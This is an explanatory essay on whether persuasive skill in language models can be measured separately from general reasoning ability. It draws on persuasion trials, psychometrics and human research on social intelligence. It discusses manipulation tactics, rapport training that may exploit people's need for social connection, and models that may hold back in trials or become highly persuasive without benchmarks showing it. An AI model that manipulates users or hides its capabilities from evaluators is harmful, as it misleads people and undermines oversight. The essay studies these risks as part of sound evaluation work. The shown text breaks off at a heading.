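# Is persuasive skill in language models separable from general reasoning ability?

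## What it would mean for persuasion to be separable from reasoning

People who discuss a political issue with a large language model often change their opinion. The model's general reasoning ability is its ability to solve unfamiliar problems in fields like mathematics, science or programming. Its persuasive skill may simply be another product of that ability, or it may be separable, meaning that developers can raise, lower and measure it on its own.

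Whether persuasive skill is separable from general reasoning ability matters for how developers and governments watch for dangerous models. They test new models mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, because these are quick and cheap to run. A persuasion trial is expensive because it needs hundreds or thousands of human participants. If persuasive skill rises only when general ability rises, developers can use a jump in benchmark scores to decide when to pay for a trial. If persuasive skill can rise on its own, a model with unremarkable scores could be very persuasive, and anyone relying on benchmarks would have no reason to test its persuasiveness.

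### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and rapport

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, are related to manipulation but are not forms of it.

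*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a different classification, used by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute divides influence into three capabilities: deception (deliberately misinforming a user), persuasion (directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action) and relationship-seeking (producing output that encourages the user to treat the model as a social partner). Listing deception separately from persuasion, instead of as a form of it, is mostly a difference in labelling. Relationship-seeking is a more substantial addition because it brings in rapport, the connection a user feels with the model. Rapport is not itself an attempt to change a belief, but it may make a later attempt more effective. Gausen notes that the three capabilities often occur together.

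The broad sense of persuasion, which includes both fair and unfair means, is the workable one for the question of separability because it matches what trials can measure. A ten-point shift in a person's opinion looks the same whether evidence or a false alarm caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. Efficacy is how much people change as a result. In their trials, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

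Persuasion might also depend heavily on reasoning along some of these routes to a changed mind and hardly at all along others. Finding accurate evidence that answers a stranger's particular objection looks a lot like other reasoning tasks, while flattery looks much less like one.

### Scale, reasoning training and rapport-oriented training

Scale is the size of a model's initial training, which researchers usually express as a number of computing operations, or effective compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The smallest model tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text, which comes to $7.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The largest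 had an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$. As developers increase parameters, text and computation in the right proportions, next-word prediction improves along a smooth curve. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text records the outputs of human thinking, including political argument and mathematical reasoning. A model that gets better at predicting all of this text could get better at both, and then persuasion and reasoning would improve together because they have a common cause.

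Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training. One kind, reasoning training, rewards the model for working through problems step by step before it answers. Typically the model writes out a long attempt, a program checks the final answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so any gain in persuasiveness would have to be a side effect, perhaps because the model can use the same step-by-step reasoning to plan an argument or anticipate objections.

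Rapport-oriented training makes a model warmer, more agreeable or more like a companion. Developers may do some of this unintentionally. They commonly train models to win human approval in short exchanges, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, suggest that this may teach models to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection. The researchers also varied warmth on purpose using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it runs. By adding more or less of it to Llama-3.1-70B, they made the model's replies range from cold and formal to openly friendly, and a check with 297 people found no significant loss of coherence. Coherence is much weaker evidence than a reasoning test would provide, but the method shows how warmth can vary while the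 underlying model stays the same.

Companies seldom change only one of these things between releases. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers of the big commercial models apply different, undisclosed post-training to each model, so comparing a large model with a small one also compares two training recipes.

### Three senses of "separable"

Persuasion is statistically separable from reasoning if, across a population of models, persuasion scores vary independently of reasoning scores, or at least vary in some consistent way that reasoning scores fail to predict. To identify a distinct ability, psychologists check whether tests of that ability agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If they correlate with each other no better than with a quiz on history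 or geography, there is little reason to speak of a distinct mathematical ability. For persuasion, the test would be whether a model's success in changing minds about health predicts its success in changing minds about politics better than its mathematics score does. It would count against separability if benchmarks predicted persuasion scores about as well as the noise in the trial allows.

Causal separability means that someone can raise one skill without raising the other. The natural test is to alter a single model and measure both skills before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues come close with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equal in scale. In a direct comparison, the later version moved opinions by 3.5 percentage points more. Scale therefore doesn't explain the difference, but reasoning might, because OpenAI's undisclosed changes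 may have improved that too. Evidence against causal separability is harder to collect, because every known way of raising persuasion would have to raise reasoning too, and no one can try them all. One clear case of separation should therefore outweigh many failures to find one. It would be reassuring if reasoning rose without persuasion, but a test of general ability would miss a rise in persuasion without reasoning.

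Persuasion and reasoning are mechanistically separable if different processes inside the network produce them. The standard evidence, borrowed from the study of brain injuries, is a double dissociation, in which switching off one group of units impairs persuasion but not reasoning, and switching off another group impairs reasoning but not persuasion. If the same units were necessary for both skills, but not for unrelated tasks such as grammar, that would be evidence against mechanistic separability.

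Such tests are difficult in practice. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find separate units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In 11 language models, the researchers looked for units that responded more to stories about a false belief than to stories about an out-of-date photograph, and for units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. They then set the top 1% of each group to zero. Removing the "mathematics" units hurt performance on theory of mind more than removing the "theory of mind" units did, and in some tests removing the least active units had a larger effect than removing the most active. The method most likely failed to find the right units, so whether the two abilities are separable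 remains an open question.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a closer pair of skills, theory of mind and understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68 across 48 models, and theory-of-mind scores predicted the other skill better than general language scores did. Together with experiments on units located within the models, these results are suggestive evidence that the two skills share machinery. The mechanistic evidence on persuasion itself is more limited. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can identify the point in a conversation where persuasion succeeds, along with the strategy in use and the target's personality. Probes can show that this information is present, but not that the model uses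 it or that reasoning draws on something else.

Persuasion could be separable from reasoning in one of the three senses but not in another. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary correlate because older children are taller and know more words, but teaching a child more words doesn't make the child taller. Model size could produce a similar correlation between persuasion and reasoning. Kearns found that the dominant factor in one large set of benchmark results appears to be a proxy for scale, and that it drops out of a statistical model that treats scale separately. If persuasion follows the same pattern, its scores will closely track reasoning scores across the models on the market, but a developer may still be able to raise persuasion alone.

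Two skills can also be causally linked without being correlated. Suppose that better reasoning makes a model more persuasive, but that the companies that train hardest for reasoning also train their models to stay neutral on contested topics. The two effects could cancel, leaving a correlation near zero.

Persuasion and reasoning could be causally separable even if they share machinery. Instructing a model to argue one side as forcefully as possible, for example, can make it more persuasive without changing its parameters. Separate machinery might not be enough for causal separation, since every available training method might strengthen both abilities.

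Statistical separability determines how reliably people can use benchmarks as a warning of persuasive skill in models as companies now build them. Causal separability determines whether benchmarks would remain reliable if someone deliberately tried to build a persuasive model. Mechanistic separability matters most to anyone who hopes to remove persuasive skill from a model and leave its reasoning intact.

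### Measuring a persuasive effect

In the trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

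In a hypothetical trial, 250 people talk to a model and 250 are in a control group. Both groups start with an average score of 47. The people who talk to the model end at 58, and the control group ends at 50, perhaps because some people reconsider when asked the same question twice. The persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points, not the 11 points by which the first group moved. This subtraction is valid because random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. The effect is an average, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Everyone may have shifted a little, or a few people a lot.

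The size of the effect depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs turn over information cards that already favoured one side. If slanted cards alone would bring people in the invented trial to 55, then the effect of the conversation measured against card readers is only 3 points. (They report odds ratios, such as the odds that a person crosses the midpoint of the scale relative to the odds among card readers, so their figures do not convert directly into points.)

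Factors outside the model also affect a persuasion score more than a mathematics score. Gausen stresses that influence depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where it takes place, so the institute regards randomised trials with real people as the gold standard.

### Correlation, the general factor and unreliable tests

A correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, so two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.40 share 16% of their variation.

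In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a single general ability lay behind this. The general factor is the statistical version of the idea: the one dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation among a set of ability tests. In its simplest form, the score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

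where $g$ is the person's or model's standing on the general factor, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_i$ is everything else, including luck. With scores in standard units and unrelated errors, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Language models show an unusually strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks to one dimension, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The first paper's benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and science but not persuasion, so its result doesn't show whether persuasion belongs to the same dimension. A general factor also only summarizes correlations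 and need not correspond to a single process. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, argued that the same pattern can appear when each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small, independent processes.

Noise makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the reliability of the measures matters. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) defines reliability for this purpose as the extent to which a measure ranks individuals consistently. The paradox is that an effect found in every experiment can still rank individuals poorly, because they differ too little from one another.

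Persuasion trials can have this problem. Suppose ratings in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 24 points. The margin of error on the 8-point effect is then about 4 points either way, so the model clearly persuades. Now suppose researchers test many models, with 250 people per model and a shared control group. The random error in each model's average is about $24/\sqrt{250} \approx 1.5$ points. If the models' true effects also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, half the variation in the results is noise, and the reliability of the ranking is 0.5.

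Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

If persuasion and reasoning scores correlate at 0.40, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the persuasion trial and 0.8 for the reasoning test, the correlation corrected for measurement error is $0.40/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$. This raises the shared variation from 16% to 40%. Two tests this noisy would be expected to correlate at only about 0.63 even if they measured the same ability, so an observed 0.40 is far from proof that the abilities are distinct.

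The corrected figure can also be unreliable. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated reaction-time experiments with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Small samples add to the uncertainty in studies of language models. With 19 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.72 before any correction. The formula also corrects only for noise. If greater model size raises both scores, they will correlate however reliable the tests are. Comparing models of the same size, or changing one model and retesting it, can show whether model size explains the correlation.

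## Social intelligence and general intelligence in people

Psychologists have tried for a century to establish whether skill with people is a separate ability or general intelligence applied to people. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into three kinds, for dealing with ideas, objects and people. He called the third kind social intelligence and defined it as skill in understanding others and managing them wisely.

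Thorndike's definition of social intelligence covered two different things, understanding people and managing them, and persuasion belongs mostly to the second. In *Social Intelligence*, a review of the research up to that point, Weis and Süß (2005) found only one later definition that included both. Most researchers measured understanding, probably because it is easier to test with right and wrong answers. The human evidence therefore applies to persuasion mainly on the assumption that people who read others well can also influence them, and that assumption needs to be checked separately.

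### The early tests

The first widely used test of social intelligence came from George Washington University in the 1920s. In its later form, people chose the best solution to a social problem, picked out faces they had studied, marked statements about human behaviour as true or false, named the mental state behind a remark and selected the best ending to a joke. Most of this takes a good vocabulary. Weis and Süß report that scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence, so the two shared up to about half their variation. The scores did not agree with other measures of social intelligence.

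Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, analysed the George Washington test in 1936. A year later, he and Saul Stein reviewed attempts to measure social intelligence and concluded that the test mostly measured the ability to work with words. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, cite studies from 1927 to the 1960s in which written tests of social intelligence correlated highly with ordinary intelligence tests but not with one another.

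David Wechsler, whose intelligence scales became the standard for adults, thought social intelligence was just general intelligence applied to social situations. The Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story* reports that most serious specialists in mental testing had dismissed the idea of a separate ability by 1960, and calls the research of the previous four decades "largely mindless".

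If Wechsler is right, two social tests should have nothing in common except the general factor, and their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. A clearly higher correlation would mean that they share something else, which might be social intelligence or a similarity in how psychologists wrote the tests.

### Several traits, each measured by several methods

A high correlation can come from the test format as well as from the people taking the test. In the same year that he defined social intelligence, Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which he thought was too high to reflect a real link. The raters had evidently let a good general impression of a teacher influence both ratings, a bias that psychologists call the halo effect. Written tests have a similar problem, because fast readers have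 an advantage on all of them.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a design that can expose such effects. They treated every test score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. To tell the two apart, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations among all the scores.

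Suppose a psychologist measures social understanding and reasoning in the same people, once with written questions and once with video. Each person gets four scores, which yield six correlations:

- The two social scores correlate at 0.50, and the two reasoning scores at 0.55.
- The two written tests correlate at 0.40, and the two video tests at 0.35, although in each case the tests measure different traits.
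- The remaining two pairs, which have neither a trait nor a method in common, both correlate at 0.20.

Campbell and Fiske would check four things.

1. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods. Here they do, at 0.50 and 0.55, which is evidence of convergent validity.
2. Scores for the same trait should agree better than scores with nothing in common. They do, since 0.50 and 0.55 are well above 0.20.
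3. Scores for the same trait should also agree better than scores for different traits that share a method. The invented tests pass again, against 0.40 and 0.35, but Campbell and Fiske thought that most real tests of individual differences would fail.
4. The traits should be related in the same way whichever method the researcher uses. If social understanding is closer to reasoning than to memory in the written tests, the same should be true in the video tests. This check needs at least three traits.

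The last three checks concern discriminant validity. The example also shows that relying on a single method can mislead. A psychologist who used only the written tests would find a correlation of 0.40 between social understanding and reasoning, twice the correlation found when the two are tested in different formats.

Campbell and Fiske used the George Washington test as their classic example of failure. Robert Thorndike had compared its subtests with those of the same university's "mental alertness" test, a measure of general intelligence. He hadn't planned the study as a multitrait-multimethod design, but three subtests from each test, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, roughly match in format.

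| Pairs of subtests | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two social subtests, different formats | 0.30, 0.23, 0.31 | 0.28 |
| One social and one alertness subtest, different formats | 0.31, 0.29, 0.35, 0.35, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33 |
| One social and one alertness subtest, same format | 0.31, 0.48, 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Two alertness subtests, different formats | 0.38, 0.58, 0.48 | 0.48 |

The first average is the lowest in the table, although a distinct social ability should have made it higher than the second and third. Scores on one social subtest predicted scores on another social subtest slightly less well than they predicted scores on an ordinary intelligence subtest.

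The figures also come close to Wechsler's prediction. If one general factor produced all the correlations between different formats, the alertness subtests would have loadings of about 0.69, the square root of 0.48. The social subtests would load at about 0.33/0.69 ≈ 0.48, and any two of them should correlate at 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23. Their average correlation was 0.28, so the general factor accounts for most of it.

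Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity, but memory did not. The kind of thinking needed to answer a question seems to have mattered more than whether the question was about people.

### Photographs, interviews and video

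In the 1960s J. P. Guilford, whose theory divided the intellect into 120 abilities, 30 of them social, worked with colleagues on social intelligence tests made mostly of photographs and cartoons, which might reduce the influence of written language. One task was choosing the facial expression that belonged with three others, and another was finding the photograph that completed a story. Guilford's group reported no substantial correlation between the tests and general ability. In 1991, however, Riggio and colleagues gave a later version of the tests alongside the vocabulary section of Wechsler's adult scale and found a single factor common to both.

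The best-known disagreement is between two studies from 1978 and 1983. In the first, Daniel Keating gave people three written tests of social intelligence and three of academic intelligence, the usual name in this literature for what ordinary intelligence tests measure. The social tests correlated no better with one another than with the academic tests, and no coherent social factor emerged. The social tests also predicted how well people functioned socially no better than the academic tests did.

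In a study of more than 600 high-school students, Martin Ford and Marie Tisak found that measures of social skill correlated more strongly with one another than with academic measures, and formed a separate factor. Students rated their own social skill, as did others who knew them, and judges rated how effectively each student spoke, responded to questions and used gestures and expressions in an interview. Kang and colleagues report that the social measures explained 18% of the variation in interview behaviour, compared with 13% for academic tests. Those percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.42 and 0.36, so the social measures had only a modest advantage.

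The difference in methods could explain much of the disagreement. Keating used written tests for both abilities, which makes them look alike. Ford and Tisak relied largely on ratings for social intelligence but on academic measures for the other ability, which has the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues criticize the same mismatch in methods in the few early studies that did find a distinct social intelligence.

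In a 1990 study, Brown and Anthony collected intelligence test scores and asked people to rate their own and their peers' social behaviour and personality. Their analysis produced one factor for the intelligence tests, one for all the peer ratings and one for all the self-ratings. The ratings grouped by who gave them, not by whether they described social behaviour or personality.

Observing behaviour directly avoids some of these problems. In 1984 Frederiksen and colleagues asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient, a task much closer to persuasion than choosing the end of a joke. Performance had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of those were negative. Weis and Süß are wary of this apparently strong evidence for separability. They would expect any real form of intelligence to correlate positively, at least slightly, with other mental abilities,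 and they point out that one kind of interview may not be a good measure of social skill in general.

Starting in the 1990s, Jeanne Day and her colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's design to social intelligence. They also used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed set of factors can reproduce the observed correlations. Researchers can include factors for the methods as well as the traits to estimate how strongly two traits correlate once the effects of method are removed.

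In the first of these studies, Wong and colleagues (1995) measured academic intelligence, social perception (the ability to perceive what others feel or mean), and how well people handled a first meeting with someone of the opposite sex. Social perception correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with success in the meeting (0.54). This weakens the case for inferring persuasive skill from a test of social understanding.

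Across the whole series, correlations between different social abilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.63, and those between social and academic abilities from 0.13 to 0.79. These ranges overlap too much to show whether social and academic abilities are separate. The factor models were more informative. Kang and colleagues report that none of the three models that treated all the social and academic traits as a single trait fitted the data. However, Jones and Day (1997) could not separate social knowledge from academic problem-solving, although they did separate the ability to think of many interpretations of an ambiguous social scene.

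In a further study from the group, Lee and colleagues (2000) estimated the correlation between general social intelligence and general academic intelligence at 0.37. This was statistically significant, but a model that fixed the correlation at zero fitted the data about as well, so such estimates can be quite imprecise.

In *Reviving the search for social intelligence* (2007), Weis and Süß tried to improve on earlier work by leaving self-ratings out of their model. Roughly 120 people completed tests of social understanding, social memory and social knowledge. The tests of understanding used written problems, photographs of faces and video scenes, and the model included a separate factor for all tasks that used words. With that factor included, the three social abilities correlated at between 0.42 and 0.50. They were separable from academic intelligence, although they overlapped with particular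 parts of it. People's descriptions of their own social skills did not match their test performance, and personality explained much of these descriptions.

A longer battery, the Social Intelligence Test Magdeburg, grew out of this work. It replaces invented problems with recordings of real people in their daily lives. Test-takers judge what a person in the recording felt or thought, and the scoring compares their answers with that person's own account. In samples of 126 students and 182 adults, the correlations between social understanding and reasoning were only 0.00 and 0.14. Social memory was much less distinct from ordinary memory, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.67.

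These are about the lowest correlations with reasoning that a careful test of social understanding has produced. But Campbell and Fiske also required a test to correlate with other measures of the same ability, because a test that measures nothing would also have a low correlation with reasoning. The Magdeburg tasks correlated reasonably well with one another, but in the adult sample they did not correlate with an established test of sensitivity to nonverbal signals. They may measure an ability that is separate from reasoning but narrower than the name "social intelligence" implies.

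### Emotional intelligence and theory of mind

Emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions, became popular in the 1990s and raised the same question. The answer depends on how researchers measure it. Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own emotional skills are mostly like personality tests, and in at least one study their scores had almost no correlation with academic intelligence. Tests that score answers as better or worse are more like ability tests. Kang and colleagues report that the total score on one such test correlated at 0.36 with verbal intelligence, while its parts correlated at between 0.16 and 0.40. The parts had almost no correlation with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract visual puzzles that requires hardly any language.

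Results like these led researchers to ask where emotional intelligence belongs among other abilities. Modern theories of intelligence usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as abstract reasoning or acquired knowledge in the middle, and specific skills at the bottom. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), MacCann, Joseph and colleagues tested where emotional intelligence fits, using 688 college students' scores on an emotional intelligence test and 15 other ability tests. It fitted well as another broad ability under the general factor.

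This result agrees in part with both Thorndike and Wechsler. If a broad ability has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor, that factor explains 49% of the variation in the ability and leaves 51% unexplained. People with high general ability will usually be better than average at understanding emotions, but there will be many exceptions. If persuasive skill in language models is related to general ability in a similar way, benchmarks of general ability will give useful but quite fallible warnings of it.

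Studies of theory of mind point to an even weaker link with general intelligence. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. *Eyes and IQ*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Baker, Peterson and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.24 between scores on this test and intelligence. Verbal and nonverbal intelligence predicted scores about equally well, which is surprising for a test that requires people to choose among words.

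A correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variation. Correcting for unreliability would raise it (to about 0.33 if the eyes test had a reliability of 0.6 and the intelligence tests 0.9), but most of the variation would still be unexplained. But the eyes test covers only a small part of theory of mind. Working out what a stranger believes about a political issue, and which argument would change that belief, probably requires more reasoning than recognising an expression.

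### From understanding people to influencing them

Sales is one of the few occupations in which employers routinely record something close to persuasive success. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (1998), Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues found that general cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with managers' ratings of salespeople but at only 0.04 with the amount they sold. Personality predicted actual sales better, with correlations of 0.41 for the drive to achieve and 0.26 for what the researchers called potency, a trait close to the energetic and assertive side of extraversion.

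The gap between 0.40 and 0.04 may arise partly because managers give intelligent employees credit for things other than selling, such as writing good reports or learning the product range quickly. Managers may also be impressed by their intelligence, which would be another case of the halo effect. Sales figures are also an imperfect measure of skill. A mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell an excellent one with a poor territory, and this noise weakens every correlation with sales. Noise can't explain the whole gap, though, because the same sales figures correlated at 0.41 with the drive to achieve.

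Later evidence suggests a larger role for intelligence in sales performance. *Drivers of Sales Performance*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, compared many influences at once and used several kinds of performance measure. Cognitive aptitude had a standardised effect of 0.23, meaning that a salesperson one standard deviation above average in aptitude would perform about a quarter of a standard deviation better, with the other influences held constant. Selling-related knowledge, at 0.28, and the ability to adapt to each customer, at 0.27, had slightly larger effects. Intelligence could also contribute indirectly by helping people acquire that knowledge, and an analysis that holds knowledge constant would leave this out.

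Sales performance is an imperfect measure of persuasive skill. A person can sell more by making more calls or choosing better prospects, without being more convincing in a given conversation. The drive to achieve may raise sales largely in this way. Controlled trials would separate persuasion from these other factors, but the human persuaders in the 2026 contests with language models differed little in persuasiveness, leaving little variation for intelligence or any other trait to predict.

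Psychologists have also studied whether manipulative people are unusually intelligent. They often group Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use other people), narcissism and psychopathy together as the "dark triad". According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, clever people are more inclined to manipulate others because they are more likely to get away with it. A rival theory is that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate for their lower intelligence. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues examined 48 samples in *A meta-analysis of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (2013) and found no consistent support for either theory. The correlations between these traits and intelligence were generally close to zero.

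Intelligence may still help a manipulator, because dark triad questionnaires measure willingness to manipulate rather than skill at it. Most of the questions are about attitudes and habits, such as whether a person thinks flattery is a good way to get ahead. If two people were equally willing to deceive a customer, the more intelligent one could still be much more successful.

Researchers on social intelligence have sometimes blurred the distinction between understanding people and influencing them. Weis and Süß cite a 1969 account by Weinstein that treats the ability to manipulate other people's responses as part of social intelligence. They argue that a test of ability should exclude Machiavellian attitudes and interest in other people, because these affect how people use their understanding. A therapist and a confidence trickster may be equally good at recognising loneliness, but only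 the trickster will exploit it, and the attempt may still fail if the victim is suspicious or has no money.

Understanding, willingness and success therefore need separate measures. In people, general intelligence correlates moderately with understanding and hardly at all with willingness. Its relationship with success is uncertain, because the evidence from sales is mixed and few studies have measured persuasion directly.

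### Applying the human evidence to language models

The lessons about measurement apply to language models almost unchanged. Comparing models on a written quiz about persuasion techniques and a written mathematics test would repeat Keating's mistake, since both scores would depend on skill at answering test questions. Comparing people's ratings of a model's charm with its score on a machine-marked mathematics test would repeat Ford and Tisak's mistake. A better study would measure persuasion in two quite different ways, perhaps as changes of opinion and as donations to charity, and do the same for reasoning. It would then test whether the two persuasion measures correlate more strongly with each other than with the reasoning measures.

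The size of the correlations in people is a poor guide to their size in language models. People's abilities develop together in one brain, and childhood health or a good school can affect many of them at once. In language models, the main shared causes are the amounts of computation and text used in initial training. Developers can also train one skill, neglect another, and copy the result freely. Upbringing and education also shape people's abilities, but nobody has that much control over the outcome.

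Physical factors also weaken the connection between intelligence and influence in people. A pleasant voice or a confident manner can help a person persuade, and tiredness or nerves can make it harder. A model that communicates only in text has no voice or face and doesn't get tired of answering objections, so persuasion might depend more on knowledge and reasoning in models than in people.

Weis and Süß treated written language as a contaminant, because reading about a social situation is unlike being in one. A text-based model, however, persuades through writing. Video tests helped to separate social understanding from general intelligence in people, but they measure something that such a model never has to do in a text conversation. This is another reason to expect a closer link between persuasion and general ability in models than the lowest human figures suggest.

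Most participants in a psychological study are unrelated to one another, but many language models come from the same few companies, have learned from much of the same text, or are modified versions of a single original. Fifty models may therefore provide far less independent evidence than fifty people. Models also differ in scale, by a factor of more than 60,000 among those tested by Hackenburg and colleagues. These differences can inflate correlations between models' skills far more than age or schooling does in a typical sample of students.

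Willingness is easier to control in models than in people, at least in part. Psychologists have to work with people's existing attitudes to manipulation, whereas researchers can instruct every model in a trial to be as persuasive as possible. Some models may still refuse or hold back because of their training, so researchers cannot tell from a low persuasion score alone whether a capable model lacks the skill or is not using it.

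## What correlations among model test scores show

Researchers can look for separate abilities in language models much as psychologists do in people, by giving many models the same tests and studying how the scores correlate. Several groups have done this with benchmarks since 2023. Most found one large general factor, but they disagree about the narrower factors under it. None of the studies measured persuasion, so their evidence on whether it is separable is indirect and comes mainly from tests of social and emotional understanding.

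### Models as test-takers

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers convert each column to standard units, calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, and look for the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation. The eigenvalue of that sum is the amount of variation it captures, with each benchmark contributing 1 to the total. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer obtained an eigenvalue of 4.50 from five benchmarks, so the general factor explains 90% of the variation (4.50/5). This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is closely related, but it first sets aside the variation unique to each benchmark.

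Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffle the scores within each column, which destroys any link between benchmarks, and repeat the calculation many times. They keep a dimension only if it explains more variation than shuffled data would usually produce. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, only the general factor met this criterion. It explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variation in each one.

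Krakauer's five benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). They had almost equal weights, so a model's general score was close to the simple average of its five scores. A second component, which accounted for 7% of the variation, separated models that did relatively well on GSM8K and HumanEval from those that did relatively well on MATH and GPQA. Krakauer calls the first pair an execution cluster, because they depend on carrying out a procedure correctly, and the second pair a reasoning cluster.

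With the general score subtracted, MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, but most other pairs correlated negatively. Arithmetic alone would produce these negative correlations, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between skills. Subtracting a model's average from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, the remainders will correlate at about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

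The clusters themselves may still be real. Parallel analysis could not have confirmed a second component, because that required an eigenvalue above 1.48 and the eigenvalues of all components after the first added up to only 0.5. The change in the grouping over time is a better reason for doubt. The correlation between the MATH and GPQA remainders was 0.92 among seven models released up to March 2024 and only 0.13 among seven released in the following six months.

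A dominant general factor could also appear if persuasion were entirely separate from general reasoning ability. Suppose researchers added a persuasion trial to the ten benchmarks, and its results correlated with none of them. The general factor, which explained about 7.5 of the 10 units of variation, would now explain about 7.5 of 11, or 68%.

A visual test may be a similar case. The team that analysed the 156 models also gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but one component, a picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true figure could easily be 0.5, but the result still illustrates that a general factor covers only the kinds of test used to derive it.

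### How many factors?

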